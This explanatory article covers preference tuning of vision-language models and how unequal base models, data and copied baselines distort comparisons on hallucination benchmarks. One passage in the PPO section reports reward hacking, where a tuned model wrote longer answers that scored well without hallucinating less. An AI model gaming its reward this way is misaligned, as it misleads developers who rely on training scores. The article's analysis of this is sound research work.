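# Unequal starting conditions in comparisons of preference-tuned vision-language models

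## How vision-language models are tuned on preferences and scored for hallucination

A vision-language model (VLM), also called an LVLM or MLLM, is a language model joined to an image encoder. It takes an image and a written prompt and answers in text. In preference tuning, a late stage of training, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark one answer in each pair as better, and adjust the model to make answers like the better ones more probable. According to *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, a survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), the original aim of these methods was to reduce hallucination, meaning statements about an image that the image does not support.

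Researchers usually support a new method with a table of benchmark scores in which the new model outscores earlier ones. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* that the published methods use different algorithms and often different base models, and that each comes with a new preference dataset, so it is hard to tell which of these produced the improvement. Most of the models involved are open research models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

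### The training stages

Developers usually build a VLM by joining an existing image encoder to an existing language model with a smaller network, the connector, which turns the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built a typical example, LLaVA-RLHF, from a CLIP image encoder, a single linear layer as the connector, and either the 7- or the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an open chat model.

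Training then follows the order described in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023). The combined model first trains on captioned images, learning to describe what the encoder passes on. It then undergoes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of instructions with good answers. For LLaVA-RLHF, the SFT mixture held 98,000 synthetic conversations about images, 83,000 yes/no questions, 16,000 multiple-choice questions and 23,000 captions. The base model for preference tuning is the checkpoint at the end of SFT, not the raw pretrained language model inside it.

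Preference tuning needs preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same image and prompt, one chosen and the other rejected. It is usually called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) when people judge the answers, and RLAIF when an AI model does. Sun and colleagues paid crowdworkers to compare answers to 10,000 prompts. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked annotators to correct the wrong segments in about 1,400 answers. The corrected text became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. These labels are used loosely, and RLHF-V involves no reinforcement learning despite its name. It uses a weighted variant of DPO, a method explained below.

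A test image in Sun and colleagues' paper shows a fire hydrant with a yellow cap. When they asked LLaVA, their model's predecessor, what colour the cap was, it answered red, which is a hallucinated attribute. Models also mention absent objects, miscount, or misstate where things are. Among the corrections in RLHF-V, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes, so a benchmark that counts only object errors would miss more than half of the errors in that sample.

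Sun and colleagues trace hallucinations to two features of SFT. First, much of the training data comes from a text-only GPT-4, which wrote about images it could not see and sometimes invented details. Second, whoever writes the example answers does not know what the VLM can perceive, so training it to imitate those answers can teach it to guess. Preference tuning adds rejected answers as examples of what to avoid, which SFT lacks.

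### The reward objective and the DPO loss

In its original form, RLHF begins with a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number. Let $x$ stand for the image and prompt together, $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Developers train the reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

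where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, here over the preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The loss is small when the chosen answer gets a much higher number than the rejected one. The VLM is then tuned towards high reward under a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out this objective, which in shortened notation is

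$$\max_{\theta}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the inputs in $\mathcal{D}$ and the answers that the model being tuned gives to them, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that this model, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to input $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the base model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, tuning could lead the model to give answers unlike any on which the reward model is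 accurate.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best model under the objective has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on $x$. That term is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Let $\rho(y)$ stand for the log of the ratio for one answer, $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Putting the result into the reward model's loss then yields

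$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In the hydrant example, the chosen answer is "The cap is yellow", the rejected answer is "The cap is red", and $\beta = 0.1$. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). The values below are invented for illustration.

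| | Chosen ("yellow") | Rejected ("red") |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −5.0 | −4.0 |
| Log-probability, model after some training | −4.0 | −7.0 |
| Log of the ratio | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Multiplied by β | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After some training, the gap is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4, σ(0.4) is 0.599, and the loss is 0.513. The pair's weight in the next update also falls, from 0.5 to 0.40 (times β), because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

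The loss depends only on the gap between the ratios. If the trained model had log-probabilities of −6.0 and −9.0, the loss would again be 0.513, although the correct answer would be less probable than before training. Yu and colleagues note in their survey that some later variants add a term to counter this. The starting model also enters the loss directly. If the reference model had already favoured yellow, with −4.5 for the chosen answer and −6.5 for the rejected one, the same trained model would have a loss of 0.644. Two groups that run DPO on identical pairs from different base models are therefore minimising different functions.

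The older way to pursue the objective is reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The VLM writes an answer to each prompt, the reward model scores it, the training code subtracts the KL penalty from the score, and PPO updates the weights. PPO therefore learns from newly generated answers, while standard DPO uses a fixed set. PPO also needs more memory. Sun and colleagues had to fit four models on each processor: the one being tuned, its frozen original, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward. The choice of reward model is another starting condition that can differ between the methods being compared. When Sun and colleagues tested plain RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter VLM, replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 13-billion-parameter one raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of answer quality, from 87.8 to 93.4. PPO also risks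 reward hacking, in which the VLM finds answers that score well without being better. Sun and colleagues saw the VLM produce longer answers with no fewer hallucinations, so they gave the reward model captions of the image and penalised length.

### The benchmarks

Seven benchmarks recur in papers on preference-tuned VLMs. They differ in what the model must produce and in whether another model grades the output.

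| Benchmark | Output tested | Main scores | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no answers | F1, accuracy (higher is better) | None |
| CHAIR | Image descriptions | Hallucination rates (lower is better) | None |
| Object HalBench | Detailed descriptions | Hallucination rates (lower is better) | None for the verdict |
| AMBER | Descriptions and short judgements | CHAIR, Hal, Cog (lower); Cover (higher) | None |
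| MMHal-Bench | Open answers | Mean rating from 0 to 6 (higher) | Text-only GPT-4 |
| LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | Free-form answers | Score relative to a reference (higher) | GPT-4 |
| MM-Vet | Open answers | Graded correctness (higher) | GPT-4 |

Li and colleagues introduced POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in an image. They took 500 images from COCO, a large collection with object labels, and wrote six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. They chose the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection, or from objects that often appear with those in the image. The last setting, called adversarial, is the hardest. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always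 says yes gets an F1 of 66.7, roughly what several 2023 models scored, so the useful range begins well above zero. A larger version has 27,000 questions about images from three collections, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

CHAIR is older and works on descriptions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, match the words of a caption against 80 types of COCO object with a list of synonyms, and compute

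$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

In one of their examples, a model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is wrong, so CHAIRi is 0.33, and CHAIRs for this single sentence is 1. With modern VLMs, CHAIRs is commonly computed per description rather than per sentence. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses 500 random COCO images and a limit of 512 new tokens, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same limit with a prompt for a detailed description. Such settings can change the score. Li and colleagues raised LLaVA's CHAIRi from 10.5 to 18.8 by rewording the prompt.

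Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions. In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues used eight prompts to make the result more stable, and reported the share of responses with a hallucination and the share of object mentions that were hallucinated. An implementation may use a language model to extract the objects from the text, but it checks them against the COCO labels. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers attributes and relations as well as the existence of objects, again without a language model as judge. For descriptions, it combines a CHAIR score with three others, which *Attention Reallocation* (2025) also reports: Hal, the share of responses with a hallucination; Cog, the similarity of the errors to those a person might make; and Cover, the share of the annotated objects that the description mentions. Cover is a useful check because a model can lower its hallucination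 rate by saying less.

MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 questions in eight types, including counting, spatial relations and objects that do not exist. GPT-4 judges each VLM answer without the image, using the question, a list of the image's contents and a reference answer written by a person. It rates answers without hallucination from 3 to 6 and answers with hallucination from 0 to 2, giving more informative answers higher ratings within each band. On the answers of two models, its judgments about hallucination matched people's in 94% of cases. The mean rating depends on informativeness as well as hallucination. The mean for Sun and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model rose from 2.43 after SFT to 2.53 after RLHF, while the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55% to 57%, so the gain must have come from more informative answers. With only 96 questions, moving a single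 answer from 1 to 5 adds 0.04 to the mean. Amirloo and colleagues later made a variant, MMHalBench-V, in which the judge, GPT-4o, is also given the image.

The other two benchmarks are broader. LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild tests how helpful and complete free-form answers are. GPT-4 rates the VLM's answer alongside a reference answer, and the score is the VLM's rating as a percentage of the reference's, so it can exceed 100. Some papers report results simply as "LLaVA-Bench", which alone doesn't make clear which set of questions they used. MM-Vet tests knowledge and visual reasoning. Preference tuning seldom targets these abilities directly, and Amirloo and colleagues include MM-Vet mainly to check whether tuning has damaged them.

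### What can differ between two scores

As a first guide, any number in a results table can be written as a sum:

**final score = base model + supervised data + preference data + algorithm + compute + measurement error**

The base model covers the image encoder, its resolution, the connector and the language model. Supervised data covers the SFT mixture and any further supervised training before or during preference tuning. Preference data includes the prompts, both answers, the source of the judgements and the number of pairs. The algorithm is the loss and its settings, such as β. Compute is the length of training and the effort put into finding good settings. Measurement error comes from the prompt, the decoding method, the judge and chance. Sun and colleagues give LLaVA-7B an MMHal-Bench score of 1.55 in one table and 1.3 in another for what appears to be the same model.

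In Yu and colleagues' table, RLHF-V hallucinates in 12.2% of responses on Object HalBench and LLaVA-RLHF in 38.1%. This 25.9-point difference does not isolate the effect of the corrected answers, because the two models also differ in other ways. RLHF-V started from a different VLM, Muffin, and had extra supervised training on a question-answering dataset, which Yu and colleagues found to reduce hallucination. It also used a form of DPO, while LLaVA-RLHF used PPO. A matched comparison holds every named condition fixed except the one under test, so the other named conditions do not contribute to the difference in scores.

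Differences between starting models cancel out only if their effects and those of preference tuning are additive, which they may not be. Sun and colleagues ran plain RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model with and without their three added supervised datasets. Without them, RLHF raised POPE's F1 from 76.0 to 78.2 and LLaVA-Bench from 81.0 to 85.4. With them, POPE stayed at 82.7 and LLaVA-Bench rose only from 86.3 to 87.8. The table gives no spread for these figures, and the reward model, which starts from the SFT model, presumably changed along with the data. Still, the benefit of RLHF seems to have depended on the earlier supervised training, so a gain measured on one base model may not hold for another.

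## Tracing what each published result started from

If the benefit of preference tuning depends on the starting model, readers need to know which model that was and how it scored before tuning. Authors usually report this, but the details may be spread across the paper, its appendix, the released code and the earlier paper that introduced the base model.

### How seven methods got their starting models

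Six of the seven methods covered here appeared between September 2023 and May 2024. At the start of that period, the field had no standard base model and little preference data for VLMs. Each group collected its own data, often by correcting or ranking answers from a model it already had, and then published the dataset, the method and the tuned model together. Some groups were working at the same time. The RLHF-V paper, for example, describes LLaVA-RLHF as concurrent work.

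To add RLHF to LLaVA, Sun and colleagues kept its architecture and trained connector, and held back 60,000 of its conversations from SFT for preference collection and reinforcement learning. Their crowdworkers compared answers generated by the team's own SFT model. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues started from Muffin, a VLM by an overlapping group of authors, and their annotators corrected Muffin's own answers. If they had used those corrections to train a different base model, they would have been training it on another model's mistakes.

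Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced HA-DPO in *Beyond Hallucinations* and applied it to three base models, including MiniGPT-4, to show that it worked on more than one. For each training pair, a VLM describes an image, and GPT-4 corrects the description using detailed human annotations. GPT-4 then rewrites both versions. Without this step, the chosen answers would be in GPT-4's style and the rejected ones in the VLM's, and DPO could learn the style instead of the facts. When the researchers left the step out, the model eventually repeated the same word or sentence.

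Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced a much larger dataset, VLFeedback, in *Silkie*. For each of about 80,000 instructions, they sampled answers from four of 12 VLMs and had GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model, rate them. They tuned Qwen-VL-Chat because it had done well in these ratings. Its average was 3.94 out of 5, against 3.98 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 3.92 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the ratings would have justified choosing any of the three.

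Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, argued that ranking two answers is a poor guide when both may be wrong. Their method, POVID, uses an existing SFT answer as the chosen response and has GPT-4V insert errors into it to make the rejected one. They say they chose LLaVA-1.5-7B following RLHF-V and Silkie, although the main models in those papers were Muffin and Qwen-VL-Chat. In an early attempt at a fair comparison, they also ran DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B with their competitors' datasets.

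*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from two base models, chosen for different purposes. For both, the model being tuned writes several answers, a language model splits them into single claims, and a labelling VLM judges each claim true or false. A larger model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, labelled the answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. OmniLMM-12B labelled its own answers, to test what is possible when no stronger model is available.

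Amirloo and colleagues later chose LLaVA-1.6-7B because it was well studied, performed strongly and had a widely used size. Their method, Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), needs no outside model. The VLM generates the rejected answers itself with almost all of the image masked, so it relies on its language model's priors.

These choices were reasonable for papers meant to show that a new kind of feedback worked, but together they produced the differences in the table below. "Inherited" means that the value comes with the base checkpoint, so the place to look it up is the base model's documentation.

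| Tuned model | Base model | Language model | Image encoder and resolution | SFT mixture | Preference data | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B (2023) | LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | Vicuna v1.5, 7B | CLIP ViT-L/14, 256 × 256 | 98k LLaVA conversations, 83k VQA-v2, 16k A-OKVQA, 23k Flickr30k | 10k human comparisons | PPO, 13B reward model |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B (2023) | LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | Vicuna v1.5, 13B | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 × 336 | As above | As above | As above |
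| HA-DPO (2023) | MiniGPT-4 and two others | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited | 2k images; answers corrected and reworded by GPT-4 | DPO plus a supervised loss |
| RLHF-V (2023) | Muffin | Vicuna v1.0, 13B | BEiT-3, 448 | Muffin's, then VQAv2 | 1.4k answers corrected by people | Weighted DPO |
| Silkie (2023) | Qwen-VL-Chat v1.1 | Qwen, 7B | Inherited | Inherited | 80k instructions; answers from 12 VLMs rated by GPT-4V | DPO |
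| POVID (2024) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna, 7B | ViT-L; resolution inherited | Inherited | 17k SFT answers; errors inserted by GPT-4V | DPO, then a version with noisy images |
| RLAIF-V 7B (2024) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited | Own answers, labelled by LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Repeated rounds of DPO |
| RLAIF-V 12B (2024) | OmniLMM-12B | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited | Own answers, labelled by itself | Repeated rounds of DPO |
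| BDHS (2024) | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Vicuna, 7B | Inherited | Inherited | 5k SFT answers; rejected versions by the model itself | DPO |

Even the two versions of LLaVA-RLHF differ in both language-model size and image resolution. The larger version has the higher resolution, so the difference between their scores can't be attributed to language-model size alone.

### Recovering the entries

Most entries come from the paragraph on implementation or training details, where the version number matters. In *Silkie*, Li and colleagues note that their scores for untuned Qwen-VL-Chat differ slightly from its developers' figures because those came from version 1.0, which is not publicly accessible. Parameter counts also need care. Li and colleagues give 7 billion for Qwen-VL-Chat, while the results table in *RLAIF-V* gives 10 billion. The difference may depend on whether the image encoder is counted, since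 the comparison table by Zhou and colleagues lists a language model of 7 billion parameters and an image encoder of another 1.9 billion.

Papers don't all report dataset size in the same unit. VLFeedback has 80,000 instructions, each with four rated answers that can form up to six pairs, so DPO could draw on as many as 480,000 pairs before Li and colleagues discarded ties. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per instruction.

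For an inherited entry, the reader has to check the paper on the base model, which can change how a result looks. For POVID, Zhou and colleagues took their 17,000 chosen answers from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, which they describe as LLaVA's SFT data. LLaVA-1.5 had probably already trained on many of these answers, so most of what POVID added would be in the rejected ones.

Third-party descriptions are less reliable than the original paper. Amirloo and colleagues write that LLaVA-RLHF started from LLaVA 1.5, but in the original paper Sun and colleagues describe the first LLaVA's architecture with version 1.5 of Vicuna. The released checkpoints have "v1.5" in their names, which may have caused the confusion. *Silkie* lists the 7B checkpoint under a name that also contains "224", although Sun and colleagues give its resolution as 256.

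Appendices and released files can differ from a paper's main text. Zhou and colleagues report in their main text that all of POVID's training took about six hours on one A100 processor, but in the appendix they report 20 hours. The RLHF-V dataset grew from 1,400 examples in the paper to 5,700 in the version that Amirloo and colleagues downloaded, and it now includes answers from models besides Muffin. Anyone who trains on "RLHF-V data" today may be using a different dataset from the one used for the published score.

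The loss itself may change between paper and code. POVID's second stage has two rejected answers for each chosen one: $y_t$, with errors from GPT-4V, and $y_n$, which the model produces from a noisy copy of the image. With $\rho$ again standing for the log of the ratio between the tuned model and the reference model, the paper gives the loss for one example as

$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,\rho(y_w) - \beta_1\,\rho(y_t) - \beta_2\,\rho(y_n)\big)$$

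where $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are weights and the model sees the noisy image when computing $\rho(y_n)$. According to Amirloo and colleagues, the public code instead computes a separate DPO loss for each rejected answer and averages the two. In the published formula, a very low value for one rejected answer can make the loss small even if the model still favours the other. In the code, each rejected answer keeps its own loss, so this cannot happen.

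A base model may also have been preference-tuned already. In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues say that they built OmniLMM-12B by applying RLHF-V to a stronger base, and that 4.5% of the objects it mentions on Object HalBench are hallucinated. In *RLAIF-V*, the OmniLMM-12B used as the starting point has a rate of 10.9%. Either the second paper started from an earlier checkpoint or the two tests differed, and we can't tell which from the figures alone. If the starting checkpoint was already preference-tuned, the *RLAIF-V* result measures the effect of a second round of preference tuning.

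### Final scores and gains over the base

A comparison of three models shows how much the base model can matter. The scores for LLaVA-1.6-7B come from Amirloo and colleagues, and the other scores come from the Silkie and POVID papers.

| Model | MMHal-Bench: base | Tuned | Gain | LLaVA-Bench: base | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat with Silkie's tuning | 2.89 | 3.02 | +0.13 | – | – | – |
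| LLaVA-1.6-7B, no preference tuning | 2.95 | – | – | 80.85 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with POVID | 2.42 | 2.69 | +0.27 | 63.4 | 68.7 | +5.3 |

LLaVA-1.6 without preference tuning scores higher than LLaVA-1.5 with POVID, by 0.26 on MMHal-Bench and 12.15 on LLaVA-Bench. Before tuning, LLaVA-1.5 trailed by 0.53 and 17.45, so POVID closed about half of the gap on MMHal-Bench and less than a third on LLaVA-Bench. Comparing only final scores could therefore make POVID look harmful or useless. It would also put Silkie ahead of POVID on MMHal-Bench, although POVID's gain over its base model is twice as large.

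Subtracting the base score removes what the base model and its supervised data contributed, at least if the effects add up. It also removes any constant bias in the evaluation, provided that the same people scored both models in the same way. It does not remove random variation. On MMHal-Bench, three answers moving from a rating of 1 to a rating of 5 would account for Silkie's whole gain. Amirloo and colleagues report untuned LLaVA-1.6-7B at 2.95 and 80.85 in several tables but at 3.06 and 78.96 in another. A shift of 0.11 in the base score is large compared with a gain of 0.27.

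The base row may also contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues report a LLaVA-Bench score of 63.4 for untuned LLaVA-1.5 in their main results, but 62.1 in their ablation table, which tests parts of the method separately. The model's other three general scores also differ between the tables. All four scores in the ablation table match the main table's row for LLaVA-1.5 tuned on VLFeedback, so this looks like a copying error. With 62.1 as the base, POVID's gain would be 6.6 instead of 5.3.

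Even with accurate numbers, gains from different base models are hard to compare because a weaker model has more errors to correct, as the two models in *RLAIF-V* illustrate. In MHumanEval, one of the tests below, people mark the hallucinations in 146 samples from Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench.

| Share of responses with a hallucination | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Change | OmniLMM-12B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
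| Object HalBench | 54.5% → 10.5% | −44.0 points (−80.7%) | 19.4% → 4.5% | −14.9 points (−76.8%) |
| MHumanEval | 67.1% → 44.5% | −22.6 points (−33.7%) | 52.7% → 35.6% | −17.1 points (−32.4%) |
| MMHal-Bench | 63.5% → 32.3% | −31.2 points (−49.1%) | 36.5% → 32.3% | −4.2 points (−11.5%) |

On Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.5 improves by three times as many percentage points as OmniLMM, but both models lose about four-fifths of their hallucinating responses. The relative reduction in error rate, $(e_{\text{base}} - e_{\text{tuned}})/e_{\text{base}}$, is therefore often the better figure to compare. It does not work on MMHal-Bench, where both models end at 32.3% from very different starting points. The mean rating shows the same pattern, rising by 1.09 for LLaVA-1.5 (from 1.86 to 2.95) and by 0.09 for OmniLMM (from 3.06 to 3.15). GPT-4V, a far stronger model, still has a rate of 28.1% in the same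 table, so there may be little room for improvement below 32%. The judge may be part of the reason, since Amirloo and colleagues found that it sometimes marks a correct answer as hallucinated when the answer has more detail than the reference. The two models also had different labellers, so they differ in more than their base.

POPE has a more visible ceiling. Most of the models that Amirloo and colleagues tuned stayed between 86 and 88, even as their other scores rose. When they checked 100 supposed errors by hand, they found wrong or disputable labels in as many as 20. With HA-DPO, Zhao and colleagues raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy from 51.13%, barely above chance, to 86.13%. POVID raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 85.90 to 86.90. The two papers may not use the same POPE score, but their final results are less than a point apart, while HA-DPO gained 35 points and POVID gained 1. Ranking the methods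 by gain would put HA-DPO far ahead, mostly because its base model started with such a low score.

A weaker base does not always gain more, however. Before tuning, LLaVA had a higher hallucination rate than Muffin over all error types in MHumanEval, at 80.8% compared with 74.7%. When Yu and colleagues applied RLHF-V's data and method to LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by 5.9% in relative terms. Muffin's MHumanEval rate fell to 55.5%, a relative fall of 25.7%. The comparison is rough, since the paper gives less detail on LLaVA's scores after tuning. LLaVA may have gained less because the annotators had corrected Muffin's mistakes, which LLaVA does not necessarily share.

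The same preference data can have opposite effects on different base models. POVID's data raised LLaVA-1.5's score on LLaVA-Bench but slightly lowered LLaVA-1.6's when Amirloo and colleagues tried it. It therefore makes sense to read the base score, the final score and the relative change together, and to rank methods by gain only when they share a base model and an evaluation.

### LLaVA-1.5-7B as an informal common base

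During 2024, LLaVA-1.5-7B came close to being the de facto standard base model. Zhou and colleagues used it for all their experiments with POVID, and Yu and colleagues made it the default in *RLAIF-V*. Amirloo and colleagues called it the "more common choice" in this literature. It was still in use in 2026, when *HaloProbe*, which presents a method for detecting hallucinated objects and removing them from a model's output, included results for LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER and POPE. *HaloProbe* doesn't address hallucination through preference tuning, so it is only weak evidence about practice in that area, but it suggests that hallucination researchers still expect to see results on this model.

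A shared base makes several columns of the table unnecessary, because every method then has the same encoder, language model and SFT mixture. The evaluation can still differ. On MMHal-Bench, POVID raises the score of untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2.42 to 2.69 in the paper on POVID, a gain of 0.27, and from 1.86 to 2.08 in *RLAIF-V*, a gain of 0.22. The two base scores differ by 0.56, more than twice either gain, although the base model is nominally the same. Comparing POVID's 2.08 from *RLAIF-V* with the base score of 2.42 from the other paper would wrongly suggest that POVID made the model worse.

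## Telling re-run baselines from copied ones

Such differences in evaluation matter most when a results table mixes scores its authors measured with scores they took from elsewhere, so readers need to know where each row's scores came from.

### Copied scores, re-evaluated checkpoints and re-trained methods

Authors can get a competitor's score in three ways. They can copy it from the competitor's paper or from another paper that reports it. They can download the competitor's released weights and score the model again, which gives a re-evaluated checkpoint. Or they can use the competitor's method to train their own base model on their own data, which gives a re-trained baseline.

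| Baseline | What may still differ from the new model | What a gap in scores can support |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | Everything, including the evaluation | A rough idea of the range of published results |
| Re-evaluated checkpoint | Base model, supervised data, preference data, algorithm, compute | Which released model does better on this test |
| Re-trained | Algorithm and compute, if the base and data match | Which method does better in this setting |

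Re-evaluation tests both models with the same prompts, decoding settings and judge, but chance still affects both scores. Re-training the baseline also removes the differences in starting point, but it produces a new model, which may be better or worse than the one originally released.

### How recent tables mark them

In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) use one of the clearest labelling schemes. Their method, INFUSE, trains a VLM to keep its internal representation of an image stable when parts of the image are masked. Their main table has separate blocks for base models they re-ran, results from the literature (marked with a diamond), and a controlled comparison. For the controlled block, they trained two competing methods, DPO and CHiP, on LLaVA-1.6-7B with the same data as INFUSE. They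 say they confine their "strongest claims to the controlled block". RLHF-V is in the literature block because it started from a different base model, Muffin.

The controlled block also shows how re-training can change a baseline's results. CHiP is a variant of DPO that adds preferences between images and between parts of an answer. In *CHiP*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 5,000 pairs from the RLHF-V dataset, while Sarker and colleagues used 2,000. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, Fu and colleagues reported that CHiP reduced the share of responses with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench by 65.3%, and the share of hallucinated mentions by 56.7%. The scores in the later paper work out to reductions of 58.9% and 47.3%. The smaller dataset may be the reason, though other settings could differ too. The controlled block therefore tests CHiP trained on 2,000 pairs, not the published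 model. To compare training time, Sarker and colleagues switched to CHiP's official recipe, which took 12.5 GPU-hours, so its training time and benchmark scores come from different runs. They say so in the text and the caption.

*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which gives easy preference pairs less influence during training, uses a different scheme to label its results. Its table lists models such as GPT-4V and HA-DPO under the heading "Reference Only (Not directly comparable)". The main block compares DA-DPO with standard DPO on three base models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an asterisk on the DPO row means that Qiu and colleagues scored the official weights from BPO, the earlier project that supplied their 180,000 training pairs.

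That row is a re-evaluated checkpoint, but the comparison is nearly matched because both models share a base and a preference dataset. The DPO rows for the other two base models have no asterisk, so Qiu and colleagues presumably trained those models themselves. The label "+ DPO" therefore covers both a downloaded model and re-trained ones. The asterisk is missing when the 7B row appears again in two later tables, so a reader who starts there can't tell where the model came from.

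Symbols can also change meaning within a paper. Amirloo and colleagues use a dagger in their main table to mark results copied from other papers. In their comparison of datasets, grey shading marks the copied rows, and the dagger marks a score that uses a different metric.

Authors sometimes draw conclusions from copied rows even when the rows are labeled. Amirloo and colleagues write that one of their models, tuned on POVID data together with their own BDHS, surpasses RLAIF-V on the reported benchmarks. On LLaVA-Bench it scores 84.01, and the copied score for RLAIF-V 7B is 64.9. But their base model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, scores 80.85 with no preference tuning, so about 16 points of that 19-point lead existed before tuning. On MMHal-Bench their model scores lower than RLAIF-V, with 2.82 against a copied 3.06. That 3.06 differs from the 2.95 in the *RLAIF-V* results discussed above, perhaps because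 Yu and colleagues revised their paper after others had quoted it.

### Following LLaVA-1.5 through six sets of results

Untuned LLaVA-1.5 is a good baseline to trace because it appears in many papers. The table lists its scores under the benchmark names the papers use. All figures are percentages except the MMHal-Bench mean.

| Source | Size | Object HalBench: responses / mentions | MMHal-Bench: mean | MMHal-Bench: responses with a hallucination | AMBER: CHAIR / Cover / Hal / Cog |
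|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, RLHF-V | 13B | 46.3 / 22.6 | – | 52.1, judged by people | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, POVID | 7B | – | 2.42 | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues, RLAIF-V | 7B | 54.5 / – | 1.86 | 63.5 | – |
| Qiu and colleagues | 7B | 54.7 / 15.9 | 2.19 | 57 | 7.8 / 51.0 / 36.4 / 4.2 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 13B | 56.3 / 15.8 | 2.22 | 57 | 7.1 / 52.4 / 33.9 / 3.8 |
| Sarker and colleagues | 7B | 46.3 / 22.6 | 2.4 | 52.1 | 7.8 / 51.0 / 36.4 / 4.2 |

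For the 7B model, the two papers that report AMBER results give the same four values. The match doesn't show whether anyone copied them, because AMBER, from Wang and colleagues, uses no judge model. Two groups that run the same checkpoint with the same prompt and always pick the most probable next token should get the same digits. The MMHal-Bench mean, which depends on GPT-4, has a different value in each of the four papers, from 1.86 to 2.42.

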